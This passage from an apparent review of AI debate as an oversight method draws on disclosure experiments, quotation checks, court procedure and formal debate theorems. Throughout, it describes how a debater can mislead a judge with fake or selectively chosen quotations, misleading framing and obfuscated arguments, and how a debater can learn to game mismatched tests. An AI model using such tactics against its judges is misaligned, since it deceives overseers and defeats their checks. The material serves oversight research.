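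Competition can also make receivers less careful. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that sellers disclosed more when they faced competitors, but buyers became more naive, which offset the benefit. A repeat of the experiment gave the same result. They attributed this naivety to the wording, because describing the situation as competitive instead of monopolistic was enough to change buyers' behaviour. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel protected, as drivers might when wearing a seat belt.

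People's scepticism in a laboratory game may be a poor guide to their scepticism elsewhere. In experiments with a single relevant attribute, senders often withhold bad news and receivers remain too optimistic about it, a well-established pattern that Farina and Leccese (2025) summarise in *Hiding a Flaw?*. But in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) found that whether buyers' scepticism adjusts appropriately depends on the context, and they suggest that naivety may be less common where features of a real situation prompt scrutiny. The presence of a competitor seems to reduce scrutiny. A receiver may relax on hearing that there are two sides, even if neither has any reason to reveal what the other is hiding.

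## Tying arguments to evidence the judge can check

Unlike the sender in a disclosure game, a language model can forge evidence. It can invent a quotation or a test result as easily as it can report a real one. Khan and colleagues warn that if the judge hasn't read the story under debate, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is right.

The usual remedy is grounding, in which debaters attach evidence that the judge or a program can check, such as a quotation to find in a text, a calculation to repeat, an input to run a piece of code on, or a citation to look up. If the check works, it catches invented facts, and the debate comes closer to a disclosure game.

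### How the quotation check works

The reading-comprehension debates use one of the simplest checks. The judge cannot see the story, so the only direct evidence is what the debaters copy from it. In the version by Khan and colleagues, a short program checks each quotation:

1. Each debater reads the whole story and writes an argument, marking the start and end of anything it quotes.
2. The program removes punctuation from the quotation and the story and puts both in lower case.
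3. It searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds a match and "unverified" if it does not. Text in ordinary quotation marks gets no label.
5. The judge reads the labelled arguments, with instructions to trust only verified quotations. The opponent sees the labels too, and can point out in the next round that a claim has no quotation behind it.

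Kenton and colleagues reused these labels in their reading tasks. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotations in yellow for their human judges and limited each debater to 250 quoted characters per turn.

An invented quotation doesn't help a debater if the judge follows the instructions. When Khan and colleagues selected arguments for persuasiveness, those arguments contained more verified quotations on average, whichever model wrote them. Weaker debaters were more likely to use fake quotations. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations.

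The check is less effective with AI judges, which sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instructions. It can also penalise honest debaters. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used a strict check that gave a quotation with a small copying error the same label as an invented one.

### A false conclusion from genuine quotations

One of the transcripts that Radhakrishnan published shows how much a quotation check can miss. The question is where a character called Dan took another, Blote, in a flying machine. The choices are a time machine factory and a prison, and the correct answer is the prison. The debater defending the factory gave three quotations, all verified:

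- Dan finds "Time, Incorporated" in a directory and tells Blote that it both makes and sells time machines.
- Dan points out a building, and Blote steers the machine towards its roof.
- Blote looks around and says, "Ah, this must be the assembly area".

All three passages are in the story. But the building was a prison, so what Dan told Blote was untrue and Blote was mistaken. The program confirms only that the characters spoke these words, which doesn't make them true.

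The debater also left out the decisive passage, in which the machine passes through a barred door and Dan says, "This is where they do time". It then falsely claimed that nothing in the story pointed to a prison. The program did not check this claim because it checks only quotations.

The opponent quoted the decisive passage, but the program labelled it unverified, possibly because of a copying error. A judge who followed the instructions would have trusted all three quotations for the factory and discounted the opponent's.

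A quotation check also ignores context. In another transcript, a debater quoted one line, in which a character laughs, as a reaction to two different events. The program verified it both times, although at least one of the descriptions was probably wrong. This debater was defending the correct answer, so misleading framing can come from either side. The opponent claimed that an old woman was using a young man to carry out a plan, and cited genuine passages about a heavy box and a passenger contract, neither of which shows that she was using him.

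The judge cannot solve these problems by reading everything. Stories in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged 27,700 characters, and the two debaters together could quote at most 500 characters per round, so showing a whole story would have taken about 55 rounds. The debates revealed 3.5 per cent of the story on average, and the judge had to trust that nothing in the rest would change the meaning of the quotes. Removing the limit would let a debater hide the decisive line among pages of genuine text.

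### Experiments that vary the evidence

Khan and colleagues compared debates that used only quotations, only arguments, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with only arguments, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with only quotations, well ahead of the usual format, which uses both. Being able to comment on the evidence therefore helped debaters defending false answers, even when the judge could see which quotations were genuine. The detective debates fit this pattern, since rhetorical devices swayed judges even though the debaters were told to keep to the facts.

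Other experiments vary the sources that debaters can consult. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-4o-mini debated whether factual claims were true. Each debater had a Wikipedia retrieval tool, a web search tool, or no tool. Those with a tool could write a new query each round after reading the other's answer. If the two still disagreed after three rounds, a third copy decided. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on four sets of 200 claims.

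| Debaters' tools | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| Web search for one | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia for one | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Web search for both | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 62.9 |
| Wikipedia for both | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 63.3 |
| One of each | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

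Each score is uncertain by about six points either way, but the pattern is clear. Giving both debaters a source helped, and giving them different sources helped more. Jeong and colleagues suggest that two debaters with the same tool tend to retrieve overlapping material and so share blind spots.

Access to a source did not by itself improve performance. On FEVEROUS, GPT-4o-mini scored 37 per cent without tools or debate, but only 24 per cent when it worked alone with Wikipedia retrieval. Jeong and colleagues attributed the lone agent's errors to irrelevant or incomplete documents.

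They also added a citation check. A model split each answer into statements and measured what share of them the retrieved documents supported. If this share was below 0.7, or the answer strayed from the question, the debate continued. Accuracy was higher with these checks on all four sets, by up to 4.5 points. But the citation check compares an answer only with the documents its author retrieved, so an answer based on a misleading selection can still pass.

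*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality of the evidence. Two debaters argued for and against each of 500 real-world claims, and a moderator gave the verdict. Both debaters had the same evidence, either what professional fact-checkers had used or what an automatic search had found, or they had none.

| Who decides | Fact-checkers' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
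|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a debate | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o after a debate | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 after a debate | 68.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 after a debate, trained as moderator | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

When GPT-4o judged claims after a debate, seeing the fact-checkers' evidence raised its accuracy by 34 points. When it already had that evidence, adding a debate raised its accuracy by 12 points. The trained moderator was 65 per cent accurate without any evidence, which suggests that some of its improvement came from learning which kinds of claim tend to be false rather than from judging evidence better.

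Neither study trained its debaters to win, and Jeong and colleagues told theirs to seek agreement, so the results cannot show that honesty is the best strategy in a grounded debate.

### When grounding makes honesty the best response

Suppose the false answer has the more convincing quotations, so the true answer wins only 40 per cent of debates unless the judge sees decisive evidence and weighs it correctly, in which case it wins 90 per cent. Let *d* be the chance that the honest debater finds this evidence in time, and *w* the chance that the judge then weighs it correctly. The true answer wins with probability

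0.4 + 0.5*dw*

Truth wins more than half the time only if *dw* is above 0.2. If *d* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.8, truth wins 68 per cent of the time and defending it is the best response. If *d* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.6, truth wins 49 per cent of the time and both debaters do better to defend the falsehood, even though the evidence against it exists and the check works perfectly.

If no decisive evidence exists, the honest debater wins 40 per cent of the time, however skilled they are. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong. In 26 per cent of them, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14 per cent it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

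More often, the evidence existed but the honest debater chose quotations poorly, which contributed to 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts. Finding the right passage is harder in a scientific literature than in a short story.

He and colleagues give an example in which an opponent did find it. The claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical support for babies born alive after an abortion. Parliament had rejected an amendment to add this duty, and a single model took the rejection as proof of the claim. In the debate, the opponent quoted the part of the Act that already imposed the duty and explained that the amendment had failed because it was redundant. The moderator correctly rejected the claim.

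The judge must still weigh the evidence correctly. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 claims that reliable sources could settle and gave the debaters relevant sources to cite, but human judges got about 30 per cent of verdicts wrong. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38 per cent of the debates they got wrong.

AI judges may not check evidence even when they can. In the coding debates of Elasky and colleagues, a critic could offer a counterexample, an input on which the proposed program would fail. The researchers reviewed a sample of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had verified the solution instead of relying on what the debaters said. The gpt-oss judge did so 82 per cent of the time after hearing only the proposer, but 31 per cent of the time after a debate with a critic. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate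 fell from 67 to 53 per cent. Neither judge became significantly more accurate with a critic. The three judges that did become more accurate verified the solution in at least 91 per cent of the debates reviewed.

Running the program on the critic's input would show what it outputs without relying on the judge. Someone must still know what the output should be, and automated tests can specify the wrong output. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another set of coding problems, the transcripts showed that some tests did not match the written task. A debater rewarded for passing such tests would learn to satisfy them even where they conflict with the task.

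### Values and forecasts

The judge can check much less when the question is whether a policy is fair, or how it will affect wages over the next ten years. A program can confirm that a study contains the figure a debater cites, but it cannot decide how much weight fairness deserves or whether past figures are a good guide to the next decade. Two debaters could support opposite forecasts using only accurate citations, and the judge would have to choose between them based on the strength of their arguments.

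Michael and colleagues caution that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions. Elasky and colleagues hope debate could break a hard judgment into smaller claims that are easier to assess, such as whether an experiment has overlooked another possible cause, but they have not tested this.

The judge could also be allowed to leave a debate undecided. One claim in the study by He and colleagues was that the premier of Victoria, Australia, had sold water rights to China. Both debaters relied on speculative inferences, and the moderator correctly answered that there was not enough evidence. If each side gets half the reward for an undecided debate, debaters have no incentive to defend either a falsehood or the truth on a question that the evidence cannot settle.

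This option creates a new error for debaters to exploit, because a losing debater can try to make clear evidence look mixed. Before training, the Llama moderator called the evidence conflicting or selectively chosen for 26.2 per cent of the claims where that was the wrong verdict. Training reduced this to 1.5 per cent, but it required thousands of claims with known verdicts. Questions of value have no such verdicts, and forecasts have them only after the event.

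## What adversarial and inquisitorial courts show about fallible fact-finders

Courts also have to settle disputes without a known right answer to check against, and they do so in two main ways. In an adversarial trial, the usual form in England and the United States, each party gathers its own evidence, calls its own witnesses and questions the other side's. The judge or jury mostly listens. In an inquisitorial trial, the usual form in continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes a typical inquisitorial hearing. The judge has already read a file that summarises what the witnesses know. Each witness tells the story in their own words, the judge asks questions, and the parties may add a few at the end. American lawyers routinely prepare their witnesses, but on the continent doing so can come close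 to a crime.

Both passive and active fact-finders make mistakes. A passive one depends on what two interested parties choose to present, while an active one can look in the wrong place or stop too soon.

### Incentives to search

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic argument for using two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. An investigator who must look for evidence on both sides has a conflict of interest, because evidence found for one side can undo the effect of evidence found for the other.

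In a simple version, one side wins outright if the court sees evidence only for that side, and the court splits the difference if it sees evidence for both or neither. Searching for evidence for either side costs 1 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can observe how hard an investigator has searched, so pay can depend only on the court's decision. Paying for a split decision would reward doing nothing, so a lone investigator must earn a fee when one side wins outright.

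This investigator earns the fee 30 per cent of the time by searching on one side. Searching on both sides raises the chance only to 42 per cent, because finding both kinds of evidence leads to a split, which earns no fee. The fee must therefore be at least 8.3 for the extra 12 percentage points to cover the cost of the second search. The investigator then receives 3.5 on average for work that costs 2. Two advocates are cheaper. Each earns a fee when their own side wins outright, which happens 21 per cent of the time, so a fee of 4.8 covers the cost of each advocate's search and leaves no surplus.

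If each search succeeded more than half the time, the lone investigator would not do both searches for any fee, because the second search would lower the chance of being paid. An investigator who could hide evidence would search on both sides and, if the discoveries conflicted, suppress one of them. But the argument is weaker for a judge who wants to reach the right answer, or whose superiors can check how thoroughly the judge investigated.

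### The burden of proof

Opposed parties can also help a court because a party's silence can itself be informative. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties, and assumed that the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure still did better, because the arbitrator can choose which party bears the burden of proof, and that party loses if neither side proves its case.

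Suppose the plaintiff and the defendant are equally likely to be in the right. The plaintiff has proof of the truth 80 per cent of the time and the defendant 40 per cent, and each presents it only if it helps their own case. The arbitrator then hears no proof 20 per cent of the time when the plaintiff is right and 60 per cent of the time when the defendant is right, so silence makes it more likely that the defendant is right. The table compares an arbitrator who draws this inference with others, including an investigator who finds proof 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses.

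| Procedure | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two parties; after silence, the better-informed one loses | 10% |
| Two parties; after silence, the arbitrator flips a coin | 20% |
| Two parties; after silence, the less-informed one loses | 30% |
| The arbitrator investigates alone | 20% |

In this example, the whole advantage comes from interpreting silence correctly, which many receivers in disclosure experiments failed to do. An arbitrator who puts the burden of proof on the wrong party does worse than one who never hears the parties.

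An earlier version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), adds that improving a party's information brings increasing returns, while improving the arbitrator's own information does not. In the example, raising the plaintiff's chance of having proof from 80 to 90 per cent reduces error by 5 points. Raising the defendant's chance from 40 to 50 per cent does not reduce it, because the arbitrator already rules for the defendant when neither party presents proof.

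### A naive jury and selected evidence

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modeled a jury that starts with a bias and naively treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has picked only what helps its case. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

This can happen because favourable evidence costs less to produce for the side the facts support. Suppose a dispute turns on how often a machine part fails. The true rate is 75 per cent, and the plaintiff will receive 64 times the jury's estimate of that rate. Each side can run as many tests as it likes, at a cost of 1 each, and show only the results it wants. The plaintiff needs 1.33 tests on average to get a failure, while the defendant needs 4 to get a pass. Each side keeps testing until another favourable result would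 cost more than it is worth. The plaintiff ends up showing 9 failures and the defendant 3 passes, so a jury that takes the results at face value estimates the failure rate at 75 per cent.

More generally, if the true failure rate is *p* and a test costs the plaintiff *k*<sub>P</sub> and the defendant *k*<sub>D</sub>, the ratio of failures to passes is

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *k*<sub>D</sub> / *k*<sub>P</sub>

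With equal costs, the second fraction is 1 and the jury's estimate is correct. If each test costs the plaintiff three times as much as it costs the defendant, the jury sees equal numbers of failures and passes, and its estimate falls to 50 per cent. So even when the jury is unbiased, unequal costs have much the same effect as unequal stakes in Hirshleifer and Osborne's kind of lawsuit.

A biased starting belief does less damage. If the jury starts as though it had already seen two passes, the defendant saves money by showing one pass instead of three, and the estimate is still 75 per cent. But if the bias is worth five passes, the defendant stops testing and the estimate drops to 68 per cent. The result therefore holds only if both sides produce evidence.

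Competition does not correct a jury that weighs evidence wrongly. If the jury counts every pass twice, its estimate is 60 per cent, because each pass now helps the defendant twice as much. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* concludes that criticisms of juries for bias or for using simple rules may be overstated. This conclusion is more convincing for juries with a prior prejudice than for juries that use a rule like double-counting.

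A later paper, *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), found that neither procedure is always better. In its model, an adversarial court takes the midpoint between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence, while an idealised inquisitor averages a neutral sample. If ten measurements come from values spread evenly over a range, the midpoint between the highest and lowest is typically off by about 6 per cent of the range, and the average by about 9 per cent. If the values follow a bell curve, the average is more accurate, because the extremes vary more from sample to sample.

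The parties may also agree on the evidence but offer rival interpretations of it. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, found that a court choosing between them is biased towards the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. The bias disappears as the evidence grows or as the court gets better at judging which interpretation is more likely.

### Experiments with judges and juries

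Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) tested whether adversarial presentation counteracts a fact-finder's prior expectations. Students judged a man who had used force after someone attacked him in a tavern. The researchers had led half of these judges to expect that the defendant was guilty. All the judges heard 50 short statements of fact, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half suggesting the opposite. In the adversarial version, one student read the facts against the defendant and another read those in his favour. In the other version, one person read all 50.

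Damaska reports that the format made no significant difference to judges who did not already expect the defendant to be guilty. Judges who did expect it found the defendant guilty significantly more often when one person read all the evidence than when each side had its own reader. This difference was largest partway through, when the judges had heard only the facts against the defendant.

Damaska accepts these findings but doubts that they show which procedure is better at finding the truth. The judges took every statement as true, so they had no evidence to test, and the presentations were more like closing arguments. There was also no correct verdict, so the judges who resisted their bias might have been the ones who got it wrong. The single reader was also a poor model of an inquisitorial trial, in which the judge asks the questions.

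Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) addressed some of these problems in several years of experiments, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*. A referee had to decide between two parties, one of whom deserved to lose and knew a damaging fact. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the questioning and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

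The better procedure depended on what the opponent knew. If only the party who deserved to lose knew about the damaging fact, the inquisitorial referee uncovered hidden facts more often and decided more accurately. The adversarial procedure did better on both measures when the opponent had a clue about the fact. An opponent who doesn't know what to look for has little advantage over a neutral questioner, even with a strong motive to find the fact.

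In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) examined the cases in which the decisive facts stayed hidden. Shin's argument relies on a correct reading of silence in these cases, but the referees did not reason as Shin's model assumes. Adversarial referees were also more inclined to divide the money equally. In a version published in 2004, Block and Parker reported that inquisitorial referees were more accurate when no decisive facts came out.

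Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested whether competition between experts helps when neither can prove anything. Participants had a minute to answer a two-choice math problem from a university entrance test, gaining 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Two other participants, the experts, saw the correct answer and each recommended a choice. One expert gained when those answering were right, and the other had conflicting interests. Those answering did not know which was which.

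Participants who heard from two experts did better than a control group who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. They did better mainly because the experts sometimes both told the truth and participants trusted them when they agreed. This benefit depends on an expert telling the truth against their own interest, so it would disappear if that expert always played a best response.

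In other versions, penalties for lying and the threat of verification often made the experts more truthful and improved the answers further. Small penalties could work as well as large ones, and the threat of verification was much more effective when combined with a small penalty. Letting the experts exchange reasons also helped participants, although it didn't make the experts more honest and their recommendations always conflicted. On a mathematics problem, a participant can often tell which of two reasons is sound.

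### Money and wasted effort

Parties in an adversarial trial pay for their own investigations, so the richer side can find and present more evidence. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. But wealth limits what each party spends, which can lead to large inequalities, so the inquisitorial procedure may be better because the state controls all the spending.

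*Settlement Quality in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Systems* (Habib, Mavroidis and Ziegler, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about settlements. Adversarial systems produce better settlements when the parties are evenly matched, but inquisitorial systems do better once the parties' costs or resources differ more than moderately, because the judge can limit the bias in what the stronger party presents.

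Much of the litigants' spending may also cancel out. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) compares the two systems by varying how much weight the court gives to the judge's own findings. In a related laboratory game, 234 participants in Switzerland played plaintiffs and defendants with 100 units at stake. The judge's findings added 20 units to the deserving side's spending in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one, and the side with the higher total won. The predicted average spending per litigant was 40 units in the adversarial version and 15 in the inquisitorial one, but participants spent 53.1 and 40.6 when cases went straight to trial.

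The deserving side also won more often in the inquisitorial version. But the judge's findings in this game always favoured that side by assumption, so the result does not cover judges who investigate badly.

### Partisan witnesses and cross-examination

Damaska argues that preparing witnesses can change what they remember. A witness may fill gaps in memory with whatever seems to fit the lawyer's case and later recall the additions as things they saw. Two simulations with psychology students, each with about 50 witnesses, support this concern. Each witness watched a film of a fight, and another student playing a lawyer interviewed them. A week later, witnesses whose interviewer had represented one side tended to slant their testimony towards that side.

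Experts can show a similar bias. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed sexually violent offenders. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the risk of reoffending higher than those who thought they were working for the defence.

Cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, is supposed to expose such distortions, but it can also make an honest witness look dishonest. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models both effects. Suppose 100 plaintiffs would win on the evidence they present, but 30 are hiding a document that proves them wrong. Without cross-examination, the court gets those 30 cases wrong.

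The defendant's lawyer wants to trip up as many plaintiffs as possible, honest or not, but the court will rule against a plaintiff who stumbles only if it believes that plaintiff is at least as likely as not to be hiding something. If the lawyer's questions trip up 24 of the 30 dishonest plaintiffs and 24 of the 70 honest ones, the court rules against all 48. It now wrongly favours 6 plaintiffs and 24 defendants, which is 30 errors again. Because plaintiffs win less often, they also have less reason to gather evidence, so verdicts become less accurate overall.

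Fluet and Lanzi found that redirect examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions, can correct much of this. If it rescues 18 of the honest plaintiffs and 4 of the dishonest ones, the court makes 16 errors instead of 30. The plaintiffs still have less incentive to gather evidence than they would if nobody could cross-examine them, so the net effect depends on how much the questioning reveals.

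### The inquisitor's preconceptions

An investigating judge avoids some of these distortions but risks favoring an early theory of the case. The judge must read the file first to ask useful questions, and so begins the trial with a tentative theory. Damaska warns that this theory will influence the questions and may make the judge more receptive to answers that fit it. Judges usually know about this danger, and their awareness reduces it but doesn't remove it. A passive fact-finder doesn't need to form a theory so early.

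Damaska supports this with psychological reasoning and does not measure the effect. Recchia and colleagues found something similar in their study, where researching an AI model's wrong answers made people more confident in them. The adversarial alternative has its own drawback, which is that a juror who is confused at a crucial moment usually cannot ask a clarifying question.

### From courts to AI debate

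The research on courts gives some support to AI debate, especially when the opponent knows where to look and honest evidence is easier to produce than misleading evidence. Fluet and Lanzi's result also suggests that a debater should be able to answer a critic, although replies added little in the debate experiments by Arnesen and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. But lawyers, unlike many debaters, cannot choose which side to defend. Courts also punish perjury and allow appeals, while a debate protocol has such safeguards only if its designers add them. Finally, lawyers have far less opportunity to study a particular fact-finder, because they may face a different jury in every case and cannot replay a trial to see which argument works best. A debater in training can face the same frozen judge many thousands of times.

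## Random judge error and arguments that depend on every step

The designer of an oversight game can ask many people the same question, or ask one AI judge repeatedly, and take the majority answer, whereas a court usually gets one verdict from each jury.

Suppose a judge is right 70 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the majority of 25 answers to the same question is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the judge is always right on 70 per cent of questions and always wrong on the rest, all 25 answers agree, and the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

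Most judges fall somewhere in between. For example, a judge who is right 80 per cent of the time on four fifths of questions and 30 per cent of the time on the rest also averages 70 per cent. Taking the majority of 25 answers raises overall accuracy to 80 per cent, because the majority is almost always right on the first group, but accuracy on the second group falls from 30 per cent to 2 per cent.

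Voting likewise strengthens whichever incentive already exists, without changing which answer the debaters should defend. If truth wins 51 per cent of single verdicts, it wins the majority of 1,001 independent verdicts 74 per cent of the time, which makes the advantage of honesty much easier for a learning algorithm to detect. If truth wins only 49 per cent of single verdicts, the same vote reduces its share to 26 per cent.

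### How errors spread through an argument

A long argument needs many judgments, and the argument's structure determines how much harm a wrong judgment does. Suppose a conclusion rests on 99 sub-claims and the judge errs independently on each with the same probability. The table shows how often the judge's answers lead to the right conclusion.

| Argument | 1% error rate | 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
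| All 99 sub-claims must hold, and all do | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| A majority must hold, and 50 do | 73% | 55% |
| A majority must hold, and 66 do | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

In the first argument, one wrong judgment overturns the conclusion. The second is almost as easy to overturn, although errors in opposite directions can offset each other. In the third, making any 16 errors does not change the conclusion.

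*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* measures this difference. In its main example, an AI agent, Alice, has written a social science paper and must defend a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers are sound and support the assumption.

Bob can test this without reading every paper. If Alice's conclusion is false, she must be wrongly counting at least a sixth of all the papers as support. These make up at least a quarter of the papers on her list, so one random check exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4. Ten random checks expose a lie at least 94 per cent of the time.

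If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry could reverse the majority. Checking one of those 50 papers at random might then find the false entry only 2 per cent of the time, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of their answers together would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is ρ.

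When 66 of 99 papers support the claim, every sensitive block includes at least 17 of those 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough. This makes ρ 66/17, or about 4. When only 50 papers support it, each of them is a sensitive block by itself, so ρ is 50. For a chain of 99 steps that must all hold, ρ is 99.

Bob can also use the weights to look for a false sub-claim. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

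Sensitivity depends on both the form of the argument and what Alice claims. If she claims that a 99-step chain fails because one particular step is wrong, Bob only has to check that step, so ρ is 1.

Low sensitivity makes a debater's false sub-claims easier to find, but it does not help if the judge then rules wrongly on the sub-claim Bob finds.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The formal results on debate treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. They define the correct answer to a large question as the one people would reach if they examined every step. The protocols are designed to reach the same answer with far fewer human judgments.

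*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) first models the judge as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument, the other, Bob, points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the outcome depends on a single ruling, so if the judge gets the disputed step wrong, the wrong side wins.

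In a second version, the oracle's answers vary, as they would if the judge were a person chosen at random. The theorem then requires Alice's procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* times δ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with a survey of yes-or-no answers. If each of 100 answers has a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, the expected share of "yes" answers changes by at most one percentage point. But a procedure that computes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd gives a different result 43 per cent of the time.

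The protocol also changes to allow for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must decide whether one study has a clear methodological flaw. She states the probability that a person would say it does, perhaps three quarters. Both debaters contribute to a random draw that comes up "flawed" with that probability, and the argument continues. Bob can stop the argument at any step to dispute Alice's figure. The judge then asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

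The theorem assumes that full human examination would give the right answer more than two thirds of the time. The honest debater then wins at least 60 per cent of debates, whatever the opponent does. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority raises this to about 98 per cent, because each run uses new random draws and new samples of people.

The number of human judgments grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even when *K* is 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers with the constants in the published protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used a computer to check a version of the theorem with different constants.

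This result still holds when people disagree and when estimates of how often they disagree are slightly off. It does not correct a mistake that most people share. If three quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, Alice wins the disputed step by predicting that three quarters will see a flaw, and loses it by insisting that the study is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some subset of questions.

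### Prover–estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step of her argument, which may be impractical for a large piece of software or research. In a recursive debate, she splits her claim into sub-claims and then splits only the disputed one further.

This saves work but allows *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that a flaw exists but neither can find it. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number has a factor, but he has no practical way to find it, so he doesn't know which range to dispute.

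In prover–estimator debate, Bob only assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice chooses a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. She earns a reward if his later estimates differ from his earlier ones in the direction she predicted. At the last stage, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

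If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither player knows which, Bob can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little.

An honest Alice needs protection against the opposite tactic, in which Bob defeats a true claim by spreading small doubts over many sub-claims. In a chain of ten true steps, for example, he could say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He would then give each step a 90% chance of being true, which is only 10 points too low, but together his estimates would imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

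The protocol therefore requires Alice's argument to be *stable*, meaning that if the chance of error on each sub-claim is at most ε, the chance of reversing the conclusion is at most ρε. The smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, which is 10 for the ten-step chain and about 4 for a two-thirds majority. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced this definition after three of its authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem, which had relied on conditional probabilities.

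The stability bound holds even if the errors are correlated, but independent errors would allow a much tighter bound. Suppose each of the 66 supporting papers has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, they will almost never overturn the majority. If 30 of the papers rely on the same dataset, a flaw in it would discredit all 30, and the conclusion would fail about 2 per cent of the time. This is within the bound of 8 per cent but far above the failure rate with independent errors.

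An online post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, raises this problem for an earlier version of the theory, which used majority votes over independent evidence to make arguments stable. Querying the human oracle cannot establish that the evidence is independent. According to the post, no specialist has checked the analysis.

The guarantees of prover–estimator debate depend on ρ and on *d*, the number of levels of sub-claims. If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every question it raises, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> by being honest, whatever Bob does. If she often answers wrongly, some strategy lets Bob keep her average reward close to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice therefore gains about 1/256 by always being right instead of always being wrong.

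The computation this Bob needs grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each split. The factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and a billion for ten, so the method suits only arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

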